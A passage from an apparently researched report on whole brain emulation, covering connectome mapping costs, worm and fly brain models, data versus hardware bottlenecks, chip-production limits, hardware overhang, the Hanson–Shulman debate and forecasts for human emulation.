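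If each of those hours is an hour of human work, proofreading a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours and cost about $74 million. A human brain would take 18 billion hours, the work of nine million people for a year, and cost about $180 billion. Proofreading therefore looks close to affordable for a mouse brain, but the software would have to become perhaps another hundred times better to make it so for a human brain. Schons estimates that once proofreading is mostly automatic, the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and the first human one about a hundred billion.

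Another approach labels each neuron so that software can recognise it again after losing track of it. E11 Bio, a research nonprofit, uses viruses to give neurons different combinations of 18 proteins, then reads these "barcodes" with coloured antibodies. In a small piece of mouse hippocampus, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as tracing in a single colour. The method would be difficult to use on a person, who would have to receive the viruses before death because only living cells can make the proteins. One of the better viruses that enter the brain from the bloodstream also reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells.

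### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

Besides the connections, modellers need to know which ion channels each neuron has, whether each synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell, how strongly it does so, and how that strength changes with use. Electron microscopes record little of this. They can also miss gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells, which are only about two nanometres wide.

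The worm provides the clearest evidence that wiring alone is not enough. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took different routes from those the connectome predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that travel beyond the synapse and affect cells with no direct connection. These chemicals include neuropeptides, of which the worm has more than 300.

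Some of the missing information may be recoverable from structure. Holler and colleagues (2021) measured the strength of individual synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same synapses with an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger, so a scan could provide at least an estimate of strength. Expansion microscopy can provide more information because antibodies can mark particular proteins in the expanded tissue. Tavakoli and colleagues used antibodies to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and to find gap junctions. Other researchers have mapped more than 20 proteins in one sample, but Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds.

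The other way to find the missing values is to record activity in a living brain and adjust a simulated neuron until it fires like the real one. Passive recordings often cannot identify the correct values, however, because many combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties produce the same activity. Researchers get better evidence by switching a neuron on or off and watching what changes.

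A connectome makes such experiments more manageable. The fly brain's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, but only around 0.01% of them, or about two million, share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) proposed testing only those. Their proposal assumes that unconnected neurons barely affect each other directly, which the worm results give some reason to doubt.

Learning is harder to model, and most brain models leave it out by keeping every synapse's long-term strength fixed. To include it, modellers need rules for how each type of synapse changes over minutes, days and weeks. Electron and expansion microscopy destroy the tissue, so each brain yields only one snapshot. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that researchers still largely cannot track these structural changes reliably over time.

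### The worm

Researchers have mapped the wiring of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in around ten individuals, but modelling it has been slow. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combined the wiring map with a detailed simulated body. The virtual worm can crawl, but its nervous system sends commands to the body and receives no sensory feedback. The modellers had to borrow many ion-channel values from other species because few worm neurons had been measured directly.

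BAAIWorm (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) linked a simulated brain and body so that each affects the other. It models 136 of the worm's neurons, divided into compartments less than two micrometres long with 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings and used them as templates for the rest. A program then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between the simulated neurons' activity were much like those in living worms. The model controls a body with 96 muscles and can move towards food in a realistic zigzag. Removing its synapses or the branches of its neurons impaired forward movement.

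This is progress, but BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only one kind of behaviour. Its synapse strengths may also differ from the worm's, because they were fitted to the recordings.

Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. By extrapolation, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. No experiment has yet recorded even 90% of one worm's neurons at once, partly because a crawling worm bends and twists too much for software to track the cells reliably.

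### The fly

The greatest success so far has been with flies. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the FlyWire connectome to build a working model of over 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. They modelled every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, with standard values from earlier fly research. They based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses between the two neurons, and used each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter to determine whether it excited or inhibited others.

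The team had only one number left to fit, a scale for the strength of all synapses. They set it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the mouthparts reached about 80% of its maximum firing rate. They then activated other taste and touch neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies, including some that silenced or activated particular cells. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct.

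Because the model has only one fitted parameter, that result is strong evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about simple reflexes. But the tests mainly covered feeding and grooming, and the model's neurons are silent until stimulated, unlike those in a living fly. The model also omits gap junctions, learning and almost all effects of internal states such as hunger and arousal.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a simulated body. Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the "uploaded" fly had "91% behavior accuracy". That figure appears to come from the 2024 study, which tested predictions from a brain model with no body. It does not measure how closely the embodied fly behaves like a real one.

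Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a much more cautious account. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the body touches or tastes into activity in the matching sensory neurons and updates the brain model. It then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two steer, one sets forward speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into leg movements. In the company's demonstration, the fly follows a taste to food, stops to clean simulated dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats.

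The brain model therefore influences when the fly walks, turns or grooms, but the trained controllers determine how it moves its legs. A real fly has over 1,000 of these command neurons. The company used a small set of them and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. It describes the simulated fly's vision as somewhat "decorative", because what the fly sees hardly changes what it does. It also says the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

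Critics doubted that the walking showed much about the brain model. *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, describes a test by Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington. The team connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked, even though the simulated nervous system came from an animal with no legs. Srinivas Turaga, who studies fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, said a random network might do as well. Shiu partly agreed, saying Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy".

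Brunton's result shows that realistic walking is poor evidence for a brain model when training has shaped the movements. It does not undermine the 2024 predictions, which the researchers checked against individual neurons in real flies. The two virtual flies' brains also connect to their bodies differently, because Eon assigned commands to neurons with known roles. A good test, similar to one Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested, would be to replace Eon's connectome with a randomly wired one and see whether the fly could still find food and groom itself at the right times.

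Better maps may help replace the trained controllers. FlyWire covers only the brain, but the circuits that coordinate a fly's legs are mostly in its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. Berg and colleagues (2025) released a fully proofread map of about 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* covers a map of a fly's entire nervous system that *Nature* published in June 2026. It suggests that much of the control of behaviour lies in local circuits spread through the nervous system, which a model of the brain alone would leave out.

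### From fish to mice

To learn how structure determines function, researchers would ideally record a brain's activity and then map the same brain. A collaboration between Harvard, Janelia and Google is doing this with a larval zebrafish, which is transparent and has about 100,000 neurons. The team recorded around 70,000 of them for two hours during nine tasks, but at only about one image a second, which is too slow to show individual spikes. They then scanned the brain with an electron microscope. Schons reports that the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and that the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026.

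The MICrONS project recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain, and then imaged the same tissue. Models of the mouse also cover only small parts of the brain. The Allen Institute for Brain Science modelled a column of visual cortex, with 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The team had no complete wiring diagram, so it estimated the connections from many separate experiments and adjusted them until each layer fired at realistic rates.

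Recording a whole mouse brain this way may never be possible. The best optical systems can record about a million neurons near the surface, or 1.4% of the total, at two images a second. Tissue scatters light, so even the deepest methods reach only a little over a millimetre down. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning the link between structure and function in small animals, then using it to fill in the missing values for larger brains. Nobody knows whether rules learned in a fish or a fly would be accurate enough for a human. If they weren't, even a complete human connectome would not be enough to build an emulation.

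Schons expects researchers to pool data from many brains, so the first human emulations would probably be generic. Emulating a particular person, as Hanson's argument assumes, would require a more complete scan of that person's brain.

### Is data really the main bottleneck?

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that lack of data limits brain models more fundamentally than hardware does. Small animals are strong evidence for this. Schons estimates that a 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple neurons, and that a gaming computer can now run a whole fly brain. If computing power were the obstacle, researchers would have emulated the worm decades ago.

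The authors, who include Shiu, have some interest in this conclusion because it supports more funding for their field. But the worm's history is hard to explain any other way. The worm could also be an unusually difficult case. Many of its neurons use graded voltages instead of spikes, and it relies heavily on chemical signals outside its synapses, so it may need more detail per neuron than a mammal does. The fly model got much further with much simpler neurons.

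Low spending also explains part of the delay. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of an animal with under a million neurons would cost about $100 million, a tiny fraction of what buyers spend on AI chips. A large increase in funding could therefore bring scanning and modelling forward by many years.

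Artificial intelligence could also speed up the research. It has already transformed tracing, but Schons doubts that the gains will extend to the whole process, because staining, expanding and imaging tissue take time however good the software is. It also takes weeks to observe learning rules that act over weeks.

The evidence for a data bottleneck is weaker at human scale, where the bottleneck depends on how much detail an emulation needs. If experiments show that it must track chemical concentrations in every compartment, no existing machine has enough memory, and hardware could become the bottleneck again. Neuroscience therefore determines both how much hardware an emulation needs and when its model is ready.

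### How slower computers would hold back the research

Scanning depends on hardware most visibly for storage. At 10-nanometre resolution, a human brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. At two bytes per voxel, the images would fill 2.4 × 10²¹ bytes, about 15% of all the digital storage in the world in 2025. One compression method has shrunk electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes (an exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes). At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month, that would cost about $4.5 billion a year.

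With thirty molecular labels, the data would take up about 560 exabytes even after the same compression, and storing it would cost $135 billion a year. Storage prices would have to halve almost five times to bring that down to $5 billion. This would take about 14 years if prices halved every three years, or 28 if a hardware slowdown stretched each halving to six. A project could save money by tracing each piece of tissue immediately and deleting the images, but the scan destroys the brain, so researchers could not rescan it if they later discovered that they had deleted something important.

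Slower processors would matter less for tracing. If a neural network performs 100,000 operations on each voxel, which is only a guess, tracing a whole human brain would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 GPU's tensor cores can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, tracing would take 83 million GPU-hours and cost about $170 million at $2 an hour. Ten times as many operations per voxel would cost $1.7 billion, still much less than proofreading would cost today. Tracing also benefits from specialised circuits that an emulation can hardly use, so AI chips have improved faster at tracing than at running emulations. A slowdown would do more harm if it delayed the better AI needed to replace proofreaders.

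Computers also limit how researchers analyse recordings. To see which neurons are active together, an analyst might compare every neuron with every other. For 100,000 neurons, the table of results takes up 80 gigabytes. Since its size grows with the square of the number of neurons, a table for all 70 million in a mouse would take up 39 petabytes, three times LineShine's memory. Analysts can avoid building the full table, but only with new methods. Even for a million neurons, basic processing takes 10 to 20 times as long as the recording.

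Fitting a model takes more computing than running it once, because a program has to simulate the brain, compare the result with the data, adjust the model's values and repeat. This is cheap for a worm or a fly, but each trial for a human brain would occupy a machine that costs about $40,000 an hour. A thousand one-hour trials at human speed would cost $40 million, which a large project could afford.

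Testing whether the model learns properly would be slower. Some changes in synapses take days or weeks, so researchers would have to run the emulation for at least that much simulated time. On a machine 120 times slower than real time, like the one that ran the Fudan team's model, one simulated day would take four months, and a month would take ten years. A machine that slow might be good enough for a first run, but finding and correcting mistakes in how the emulation forms memories would require hardware that runs it close to real time. Slower progress in computer memory or in the links between chips could therefore delay the neuroscience too.

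Researchers might also derive learning rules by simulating the molecules inside a synapse and seeing how its strength changes, rather than by fitting the rules to experiments. Bartol and colleagues (2025) simulated one chain of chemical reactions in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron's branch that receives a synapse. Simulating ten seconds of activity took roughly ten days on one node of a supercomputer. At that rate, an hour of activity would take about ten years on the same node, and a full account of learning would include many more reactions.

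A machine with thousands of nodes could run many such simulations at once, but no single simulation would finish sooner unless programmers could split it among nodes. Higher clock speeds would also shorten each run, but they have barely risen in 20 years. Better algorithms could help a great deal by tracking fewer molecules or taking larger time steps. Laboratories can also measure learning directly in neurons grown in dishes, but those cells take one to three months to mature, however fast the computers are.

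## Could limits on chip production delay emulation, and would it then arrive more gradually?

Governments, as well as physical limits, could slow the progress of chips. In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), the essayist Gwern argued that regulating a small number of chip factories could delay emulation everywhere. Such rules would now come too late to prevent a first emulation of moderate detail, because large enough machines already exist. They could still delay cheap emulations by decades, so fewer copies could run when the first emulation arrived.

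### Gwern's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Emulation needs enormous computing power.
2. Computers will become that powerful only if Moore's law continues.
3. Moore's law depends on mass production in ever more advanced chip factories, or "fabs", which are few and very expensive.
4. Governments can regulate or close fabs, and so can delay emulation.

Gwern used the 2008 roadmap's range of 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for the computing power emulation would need. He expected the largest supercomputers to reach the low end in 2019 and the high end in 2111. He wanted to know whether emulation or AI written from scratch would come first. Emulation relies more on hardware, so slower chips would make it less likely to come first. He did not claim that this was desirable, and he warned that slower economic growth causes deaths.

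The third step has held up well. In 2012, 20 companies could make chips with 130-nanometre features, but only five could make them at 20 or 22 nanometres. Today TSMC, Samsung and Intel make nearly all of the most advanced processors, and all three buy their most advanced printing machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

The cost of fabs keeps the number of chipmakers small. By Gwern's figures, a leading fab cost $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and one that TSMC plans for 2028 will cost over $32 billion. At that rate, the cost doubles about every seven years, rather than every three or four as in "Moore's second law", the rule of thumb he cites. He thought a fab might cost $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s, but at the slower rate the cost would not reach that level until about 2040.

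He also collected cases of small accidents with large effects. In December 2010, a 0.07-second power dip at a Toshiba plant cut the world's output of flash memory by an estimated 7.5% that quarter. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit the centre of the country's hard drive industry, which made a quarter of the world's drives. The backup company Backblaze's cost per gigabyte took two years to return to its pre-flood level.

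Hard drive prices did not return to their old trend once factories reopened, even though a temporary shortage doesn't make drives harder to produce. Gwern extrapolated the old trend from prices after the floods and predicted 79 gigabytes per dollar by August 2014, but found only 33. The floods may not have been the main reason, though. Mergers had reduced the industry to three manufacturers, and prices were still falling unusually slowly in 2017. The case is good evidence that an accident can set an industry back two years, but weaker evidence that it can slow progress permanently.

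### Would governments do it?

Gwern compared limiting chip production to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Only eight countries had such weapons when he wrote, though many people had once thought their spread was inevitable. A country trying to continue Moore's law alone would face a harder problem than one building nuclear weapons, because it would have to keep improving its chips instead of copying an old design.

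The nuclear treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, so they had a reason to enforce it, but a treaty limiting chip production would require the leading producers to give up their own progress. Any country that refused would gain an advantage. Agreements on carbon emissions have the same difficulty.

Gwern largely accepted that politics was the weak point. He was almost certain that no country would ever attack chip fabs to delay AI, since the United States had not attacked the Soviet Union to keep it from getting the atomic bomb. He also thought China was very unlikely to join an agreement that put its growth at risk. Berglas proposed a ban on making faster computers but later decided that restricting hardware would not work.

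Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Governments are evidently willing to exploit the industry's concentration, but so far they have done so to hold back a rival while still advancing themselves. Despite these restrictions, China has LineShine, one of the few machines with enough memory for a human emulation.

Rules that only made chips more expensive might not slow progress much either. When memory prices surged in 2026, customers still bought slightly more memory than the year before. Profits from sales like these help pay for new fabs.

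### Existing machines

The first step of the argument has weakened the most. If five-compartment neurons and event-driven synapses are good enough, LineShine could in theory run a human emulation now, though more slowly than real time. A ban on better chips would not remove that machine, and the date of the first emulation would still depend on scanning and neuroscience.

A ban would affect the price much more. An emulation would cost about $40,000 per hour of thought, 200 times as much as a senior professional. If chips stopped improving today, the price could still fall somewhat, because manufacturers could accept lower profits and programmers could find savings. But unless those savings were very large, emulations would remain too expensive for ordinary work as long as the ban lasted.

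The first step of Gwern's argument is also stronger if emulation needs finer detail. A model that tracks chemical concentrations needs about 77 times as much memory as LineShine has, so limits on chip production could delay even a first run.

Regulators would have to limit memory chips to delay emulation much, because limiting processors would do little if memory kept getting cheaper. Gwern measured the hardware requirement in FLOP/s, but the event-driven emulation needs the computing power of only 5,000 H100 GPUs and the memory of 40,000, or 20,000 if designers can leave out half the synapses. Memory production is also concentrated, with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron making most of the world's DRAM.

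Limits intended for AI would not necessarily affect emulation. A cap on the computation used to train a model would not stop anyone from running an emulation. A worldwide cap on the size of computing clusters could prevent it if the cap was well below 20,000 H100s and also covered machines with large amounts of ordinary memory.

### Why it matters which ingredient comes last

Hanson would prefer computing power to be the last requirement for emulation to be met. In *Bad Emulation Advance*, he reasoned that computers improve steadily and that many competing companies make them. If it were the last, the first emulations would be expensive, and they would take over jobs slowly as their cost fell.

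He expected more disruption if scanning came last. Scanning is a small industry, so one large investment could produce a surprise. The first successful scan could also supply billions of copies of one person, which might fill most jobs before anyone had scanned a hundred brains. He thought the worst order was for models of brain cells to come last, because a sudden insight could then make emulation possible with almost no warning. He therefore complained when the US military research agency DARPA paid for brain-like computing hardware, because faster hardware made the gradual outcome less likely.

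Sandberg agrees that hardware-limited emulation would give plenty of warning. Researchers would emulate small animals first, and everyone could see that emulating a human required only a larger computer. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, or about ten doublings. As a rough estimate, if the computing needed grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a project with a fixed budget could emulate a mouse about 20 years before a human when computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and 40 years before when it doubles every four. Increasing the budget after the mouse emulation would shorten the gap.

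There would be no such warning if the science came last. By the time researchers finished the model, computers would already be powerful enough to emulate one human, and perhaps a great many. This surplus is called the hardware overhang. Salamon (2011) described it for software minds in general, noting that they might run far faster than people from the start if hardware had not been the limiting factor. Communication between chips limits an emulation on a GPU cluster to perhaps a few tens of times real time, so most of the surplus would go into running more copies.

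### Hanson and Shulman on the first cheap emulations

In November 2008 Hanson debated the consequences with Carl Shulman, who studied the risks of advanced AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange.

Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once they could get a 1% chance of success for less than a billion dollars. He thought the first success would attract so much investment that the leader would be no more than about a year ahead of its rivals. Regulators and customers would take months or years to adjust. Some owners would become enormously rich, but he saw no way for one project to take over the world.

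Shulman thought Hanson had overlooked who would do the next round of research. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can use copies of its own engineers to make emulation cheaper still. Let s be the researcher-years already spent on improving the design, h the amount of hardware and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

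ds/dt = h × e(s).

If e is proportional to s, so that e = as for some constant a, knowledge doubles every (ln 2)/(ah) years, and a project with ten times as much hardware doubles its knowledge ten times as fast. If e rises only with the square root of s, e grows by a fixed amount each year, so its percentage gains keep shrinking. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Shulman concluded that progress could become very slow with little hardware, while ten times as much could cause an explosion of progress. He imagined a government giving the project much of its country's computing capacity, enough to run many millions of copies.

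Hanson replied that making the first cheap emulations brings wealth but no special advantage in making cheaper ones. A firm that uses its emulations for research gives up the rent they could have earned, so the research costs it as much as it would cost a rival who rented them. Shulman answered that a firm could refuse to rent out its emulations and keep the design secret. Another participant, the economist James Miller, pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow money to catch up.

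Much of the disagreement depends on how well a project could keep its secrets, but the amount of hardware also matters. Buyers spent $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, enough to buy about 2.3 million H100s at that year's price. Those chips could run roughly 115 emulations at 20,000 GPUs each. Shulman assumed that thousands of people would already be working on the problem, so adding 115 emulations would hardly speed up the work.

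Once emulations cost 200 times less and could compete with senior professionals, the same spending would support about 23,000 of them, all working day and night. That is far fewer than many millions, but it might still speed up research considerably, and a government could take over more than one quarter's worth of chips. Shulman's scenario becomes much more plausible if hardware improves for decades before the science is ready.

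### Early and gradual, or late and sudden?

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, responded to a popular forecast that cheap human-level hardware would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. As Sandberg (2010) summarised their reply in *Why early singularities are softer*, hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. They suspected that the limit was research that has to be done in sequence. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand working for ten, because each experiment depends on the results of earlier ones.

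They concluded that if hardware is the limit, the first human-level system will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and growth afterwards will depend on getting more. If software is the limit, they expected the system to arrive later, with a large overhang of available computing power and rapid change. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for an outcome that was both late and smooth.

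AI has since depended heavily on growing spending on chips, which fits the hardware-limited case better. Emulation looks more like the other case. Sandberg noted in 2010 that slow progress in neuroscience could hold emulation back while it built up its own hardware overhang, and this now appears to have happened.

His 2014 model estimates the size of the overhang. He defined "overshoot" as the number of emulations that a million dollars can run when emulation arrives. When hardware comes last, the project can only just afford one emulation, at a cost of between a million and a billion dollars, so overshoot is between 0.001 and 1 by definition. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, the most typical results are below 1,000, but the top quarter reach several billion and the top tenth reach 10¹⁶.

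The highest figures are not believable as forecasts. Even if each emulation used only 20 watts, as a brain does, 10¹⁶ of them would need more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Sandberg was unsure how plausible these cases were. They occur when the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after decades of rapid hardware progress. With his older set of computer prices, the typical overshoot was about the same but the extremes were smaller.

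In the more informative version of the model, which has the slowest hardware growth, overshoots are generally mild and the median arrival is 2115. Such a late, gradual arrival seemed hard to defend in 2010 because the argument then assumed that hardware would keep improving quickly while researchers worked on the software.

### The same date with fewer copies

A slowdown can therefore make emulation arrive more gradually without delaying it. Suppose, for illustration, that scanning and brain modelling will be ready in 30 years, and that an emulation would cost $40,000 per hour of thought on today's hardware. The table shows what happens at different rates of hardware progress, counting both processors and memory.

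| Doubling time | Cost per hour when the first emulation arrives | Emulations that $60 billion of chips can run | When the cost reaches $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $1.20 | 3.8 million | 15 years before the first emulation |
| 4 years | $220 | 21,000 | Within a year after it |
| 8 years | $3,000 | 1,600 | 31 years after it |

The first emulation arrives on the same date in every row. In the top row, it is cheaper than almost any human worker on that date, and the chips bought in one quarter could run millions of copies. In the bottom row, people have three decades to adjust before emulations compete even with senior professionals.

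Faster science would also reduce the overhang. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg considered deliberately slowing Moore's law but doubted that anyone would want to. He preferred to put more work into scanning and neuroscience immediately, so that emulation would arrive when computers were barely good enough. That would avoid the economic cost of slower chips but give society less time to prepare before the first emulation.

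### When the science finishes first

A long enough slowdown would also postpone the first emulation. Suppose the emulation has to track chemical concentrations, which would take far more memory than any machine has today. If memory doubled every two or four years, machines would have enough within 30 years, so a model that took 30 years to develop would still be the last thing needed. If memory doubled every eight years, no machine could run the model until 20 years after it was finished.

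One benefit of the wait is that researchers could scan many people in the meantime, making copies of a single person less likely to dominate. But a wait imposed by governments could end abruptly. If engineers kept designing better chips during a ban on making them, manufacturers could use years of improvements as soon as the ban was lifted and they had built new fabs. A country that secretly broke the ban might be the only one able to run large numbers of emulations.

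Better software could also end the gradual period early. Hanson expected engineers to find savings of several orders of magnitude soon after the first success, by simplifying the emulation and checking that it stayed sane. Savings of that size would close the 200-fold cost gap without better hardware. In the same debate, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could save so much without understanding how the brain worked. Memory requirements are another reason for doubt, because switching to event-driven updates saves computation but no memory.

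Years of warning could also start a race. Miller imagined a first emulation that ran at a tenth of human speed on billions of dollars' worth of rented hardware. He expected governments to spend trillions once everyone saw that the cost would fall, and he feared that the United States and China would each take risks to build emulations first. A trillion dollars is a thousand times the largest budget in Sandberg's model, so a government willing to spend that much would not have to wait for ten doublings of hardware progress, which would take 40 years if each doubling took four.

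## When do forecasters expect emulated minds?

Recent forecasts for the first human emulation range from the late 2040s to about 2125. They differ partly because forecasters count different things as an emulation, and few say how quickly they expect hardware to improve. Most forecasters expect AI to match human abilities long before anyone emulates a human brain.

### The dates in the 2008 roadmap

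Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing power to run a human emulation in real time, assuming that Moore's law continued unchanged. They used two trends in computing power per dollar, which had doubled about every 1.1 years for supercomputers and every 1.9 years for ordinary computers. The last column of the table below updates their dates, using the 2025 price of an H100 GPU as the starting point and the 2.5-year doubling time that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's data-centre chips.

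| Level of detail | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend | Updated for GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neurons | 2019 | 2042 | 2047 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 2033 | 2068 | 2080 |
| 6, chemical concentrations | 2044 | 2087 | 2105 |

The first date passed without an emulation partly because computer prices fell more slowly than forecast. A million dollars now buys about 38 H100s, which together have roughly 1/390 of the computing power that level 4 needs. The forecast for memory was even further off. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures imply that a billion dollars would have bought the 8 petabytes for level 4 by about 2005, but the El Capitan supercomputer had only 5.4 petabytes in 2024. Their slower trend for processors was more accurate, implying that a billion dollars would buy enough computing power for level 4 in 2023. El Capitan exceeded that amount a year later.

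A more basic reason is that these dates were only for when computers would be powerful enough. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that modest computer clusters could already simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies, with each neuron divided into compartments. Eighteen years later, nobody has produced a convincing emulation of any of them.

The roadmap is best known for concluding that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. The supercomputer trend easily supports this, but on the slower trend only a billion-dollar project could afford the hardware by then, in about 2049. Sandberg's 2014 model, which also accounted for scanning and neuroscience, gave a median date of 2064.

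### Hanson's century

Hanson's forecast, which he also gave to Horgan, is looser. He expects that in roughly a century emulations will be cheap enough to replace people in almost all jobs, which is much harder to achieve than running a first emulation.

In his talk *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson said the date depends on how finely engineers have to model the brain, but he expected even the worst case to take about a century. His own argument about hardware suggests that the worst case could take longer. If computing power per dollar now grew at half the rate measured for GPUs, a million dollars would not buy enough computing power for a level 5 emulation until about 2134.

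### Schons and the Allen Institute

Schons gave a more specific forecast in 2026, predicting a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both depend on researchers first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, which Schons thinks could happen in three to eight years. But the mouse emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, which at the late end would be close to 2100.

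Schons expects data to be the last requirement met, so the forecast depends little on hardware growth. A human emulation using the simplest neuron models would need about 20,000 of today's GPUs, although they would spend most of their time moving data. The emulation would be of a generic human brain, not a particular person's.

The forecast date for a mouse emulation leaves little room for delay. A project that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping the whole brain would take up to 17 years. Schons thinks newer methods could map it in about five years, but researchers would still have to turn the map into a working model before the decade ended.

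The forecast date for human emulation depends on two further advances. Scanning has to become much cheaper, because Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost $100 billion, more than the forecast allows for the entire emulation. Researchers also need a way to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, an approach that Schons calls speculative.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, wrote that human emulation was probably a few decades away. The article describes the 2025 report that Schons led and repeats the estimate of three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish. Because it relies on that report, which an institute researcher, Anton Arkhipov, co-authored, the article is not independent support for Schons's forecast.

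### A survey and a forecasting site

Neuroscientists outside the field gave much later dates. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. They asked by which year each person was 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation of each species would exist. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
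|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median neuroscientist therefore expects to wait longer for a worm than Schons expects to wait for a fly. The survey's stricter standard explains some of the difference. An emulation had to behave indistinguishably from the particular brain it copied, so a generic human brain would not count. The survey also predates the 2025 advances in tracing neurons and imaging expanded tissue, which are a large part of Schons's case.

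The date for human emulation is imprecise because the only options after 2095 were 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". Fewer than 8% of the people invited responded, but the invitation did not mention emulation, so enthusiasts had no special reason to take part.

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. The median respondent gave only a 62% chance that an emulation made from a complete structural map of an animal's brain and detailed recordings of its cells could, even in theory, reproduce the animal's long-term memories. Yet at least half of those who answered were 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200. Either they expect scientists to find another source of data, or they did not think both questions through.

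Estimates on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, fall between Schons's and the survey's. In late 2025, the median forecast for *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, with 173 participants.

A smaller group of 41 forecast what the first emulation would cost to run. In June 2026, their median in Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* was about $5,300 per hour of the emulation's experience, with a range from $90 to $236,000. That is surprisingly expensive for 2073, the median date for the first emulation. An emulation with five-compartment neurons would cost about $40,000 an hour on today's hardware, and if the price halved every 2.5 years, it would fall to about nine cents by then. The two medians are consistent only if hardware progress almost stops or the first emulation needs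 about 60,000 times as much computing as the five-compartment model. The second possibility is plausible, since level 5 needs about 30,000 times as much.

| Forecast | What counts as success | Date for a human | What comes last | Hardware growth assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | A million dollars buys the computing for level 5 | 2033 or 2068 | Hardware is the only ingredient covered | Doubling every 1.1 or 1.9 years |
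| Hanson | Emulations replace people in almost all jobs | Within about a century | Not specified | Slower than in the past |
| Schons | A convincing generic brain | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Data about the brain | None specified |
| Allen Institute | A model that works for the same reasons as a brain | A few decades away | Not specified | None specified |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | A copy that behaves like one particular brain | 2125 | Not asked | Not asked |
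| Metaculus | A human brain "emulated in full" | 2073 | Not asked | Not asked |

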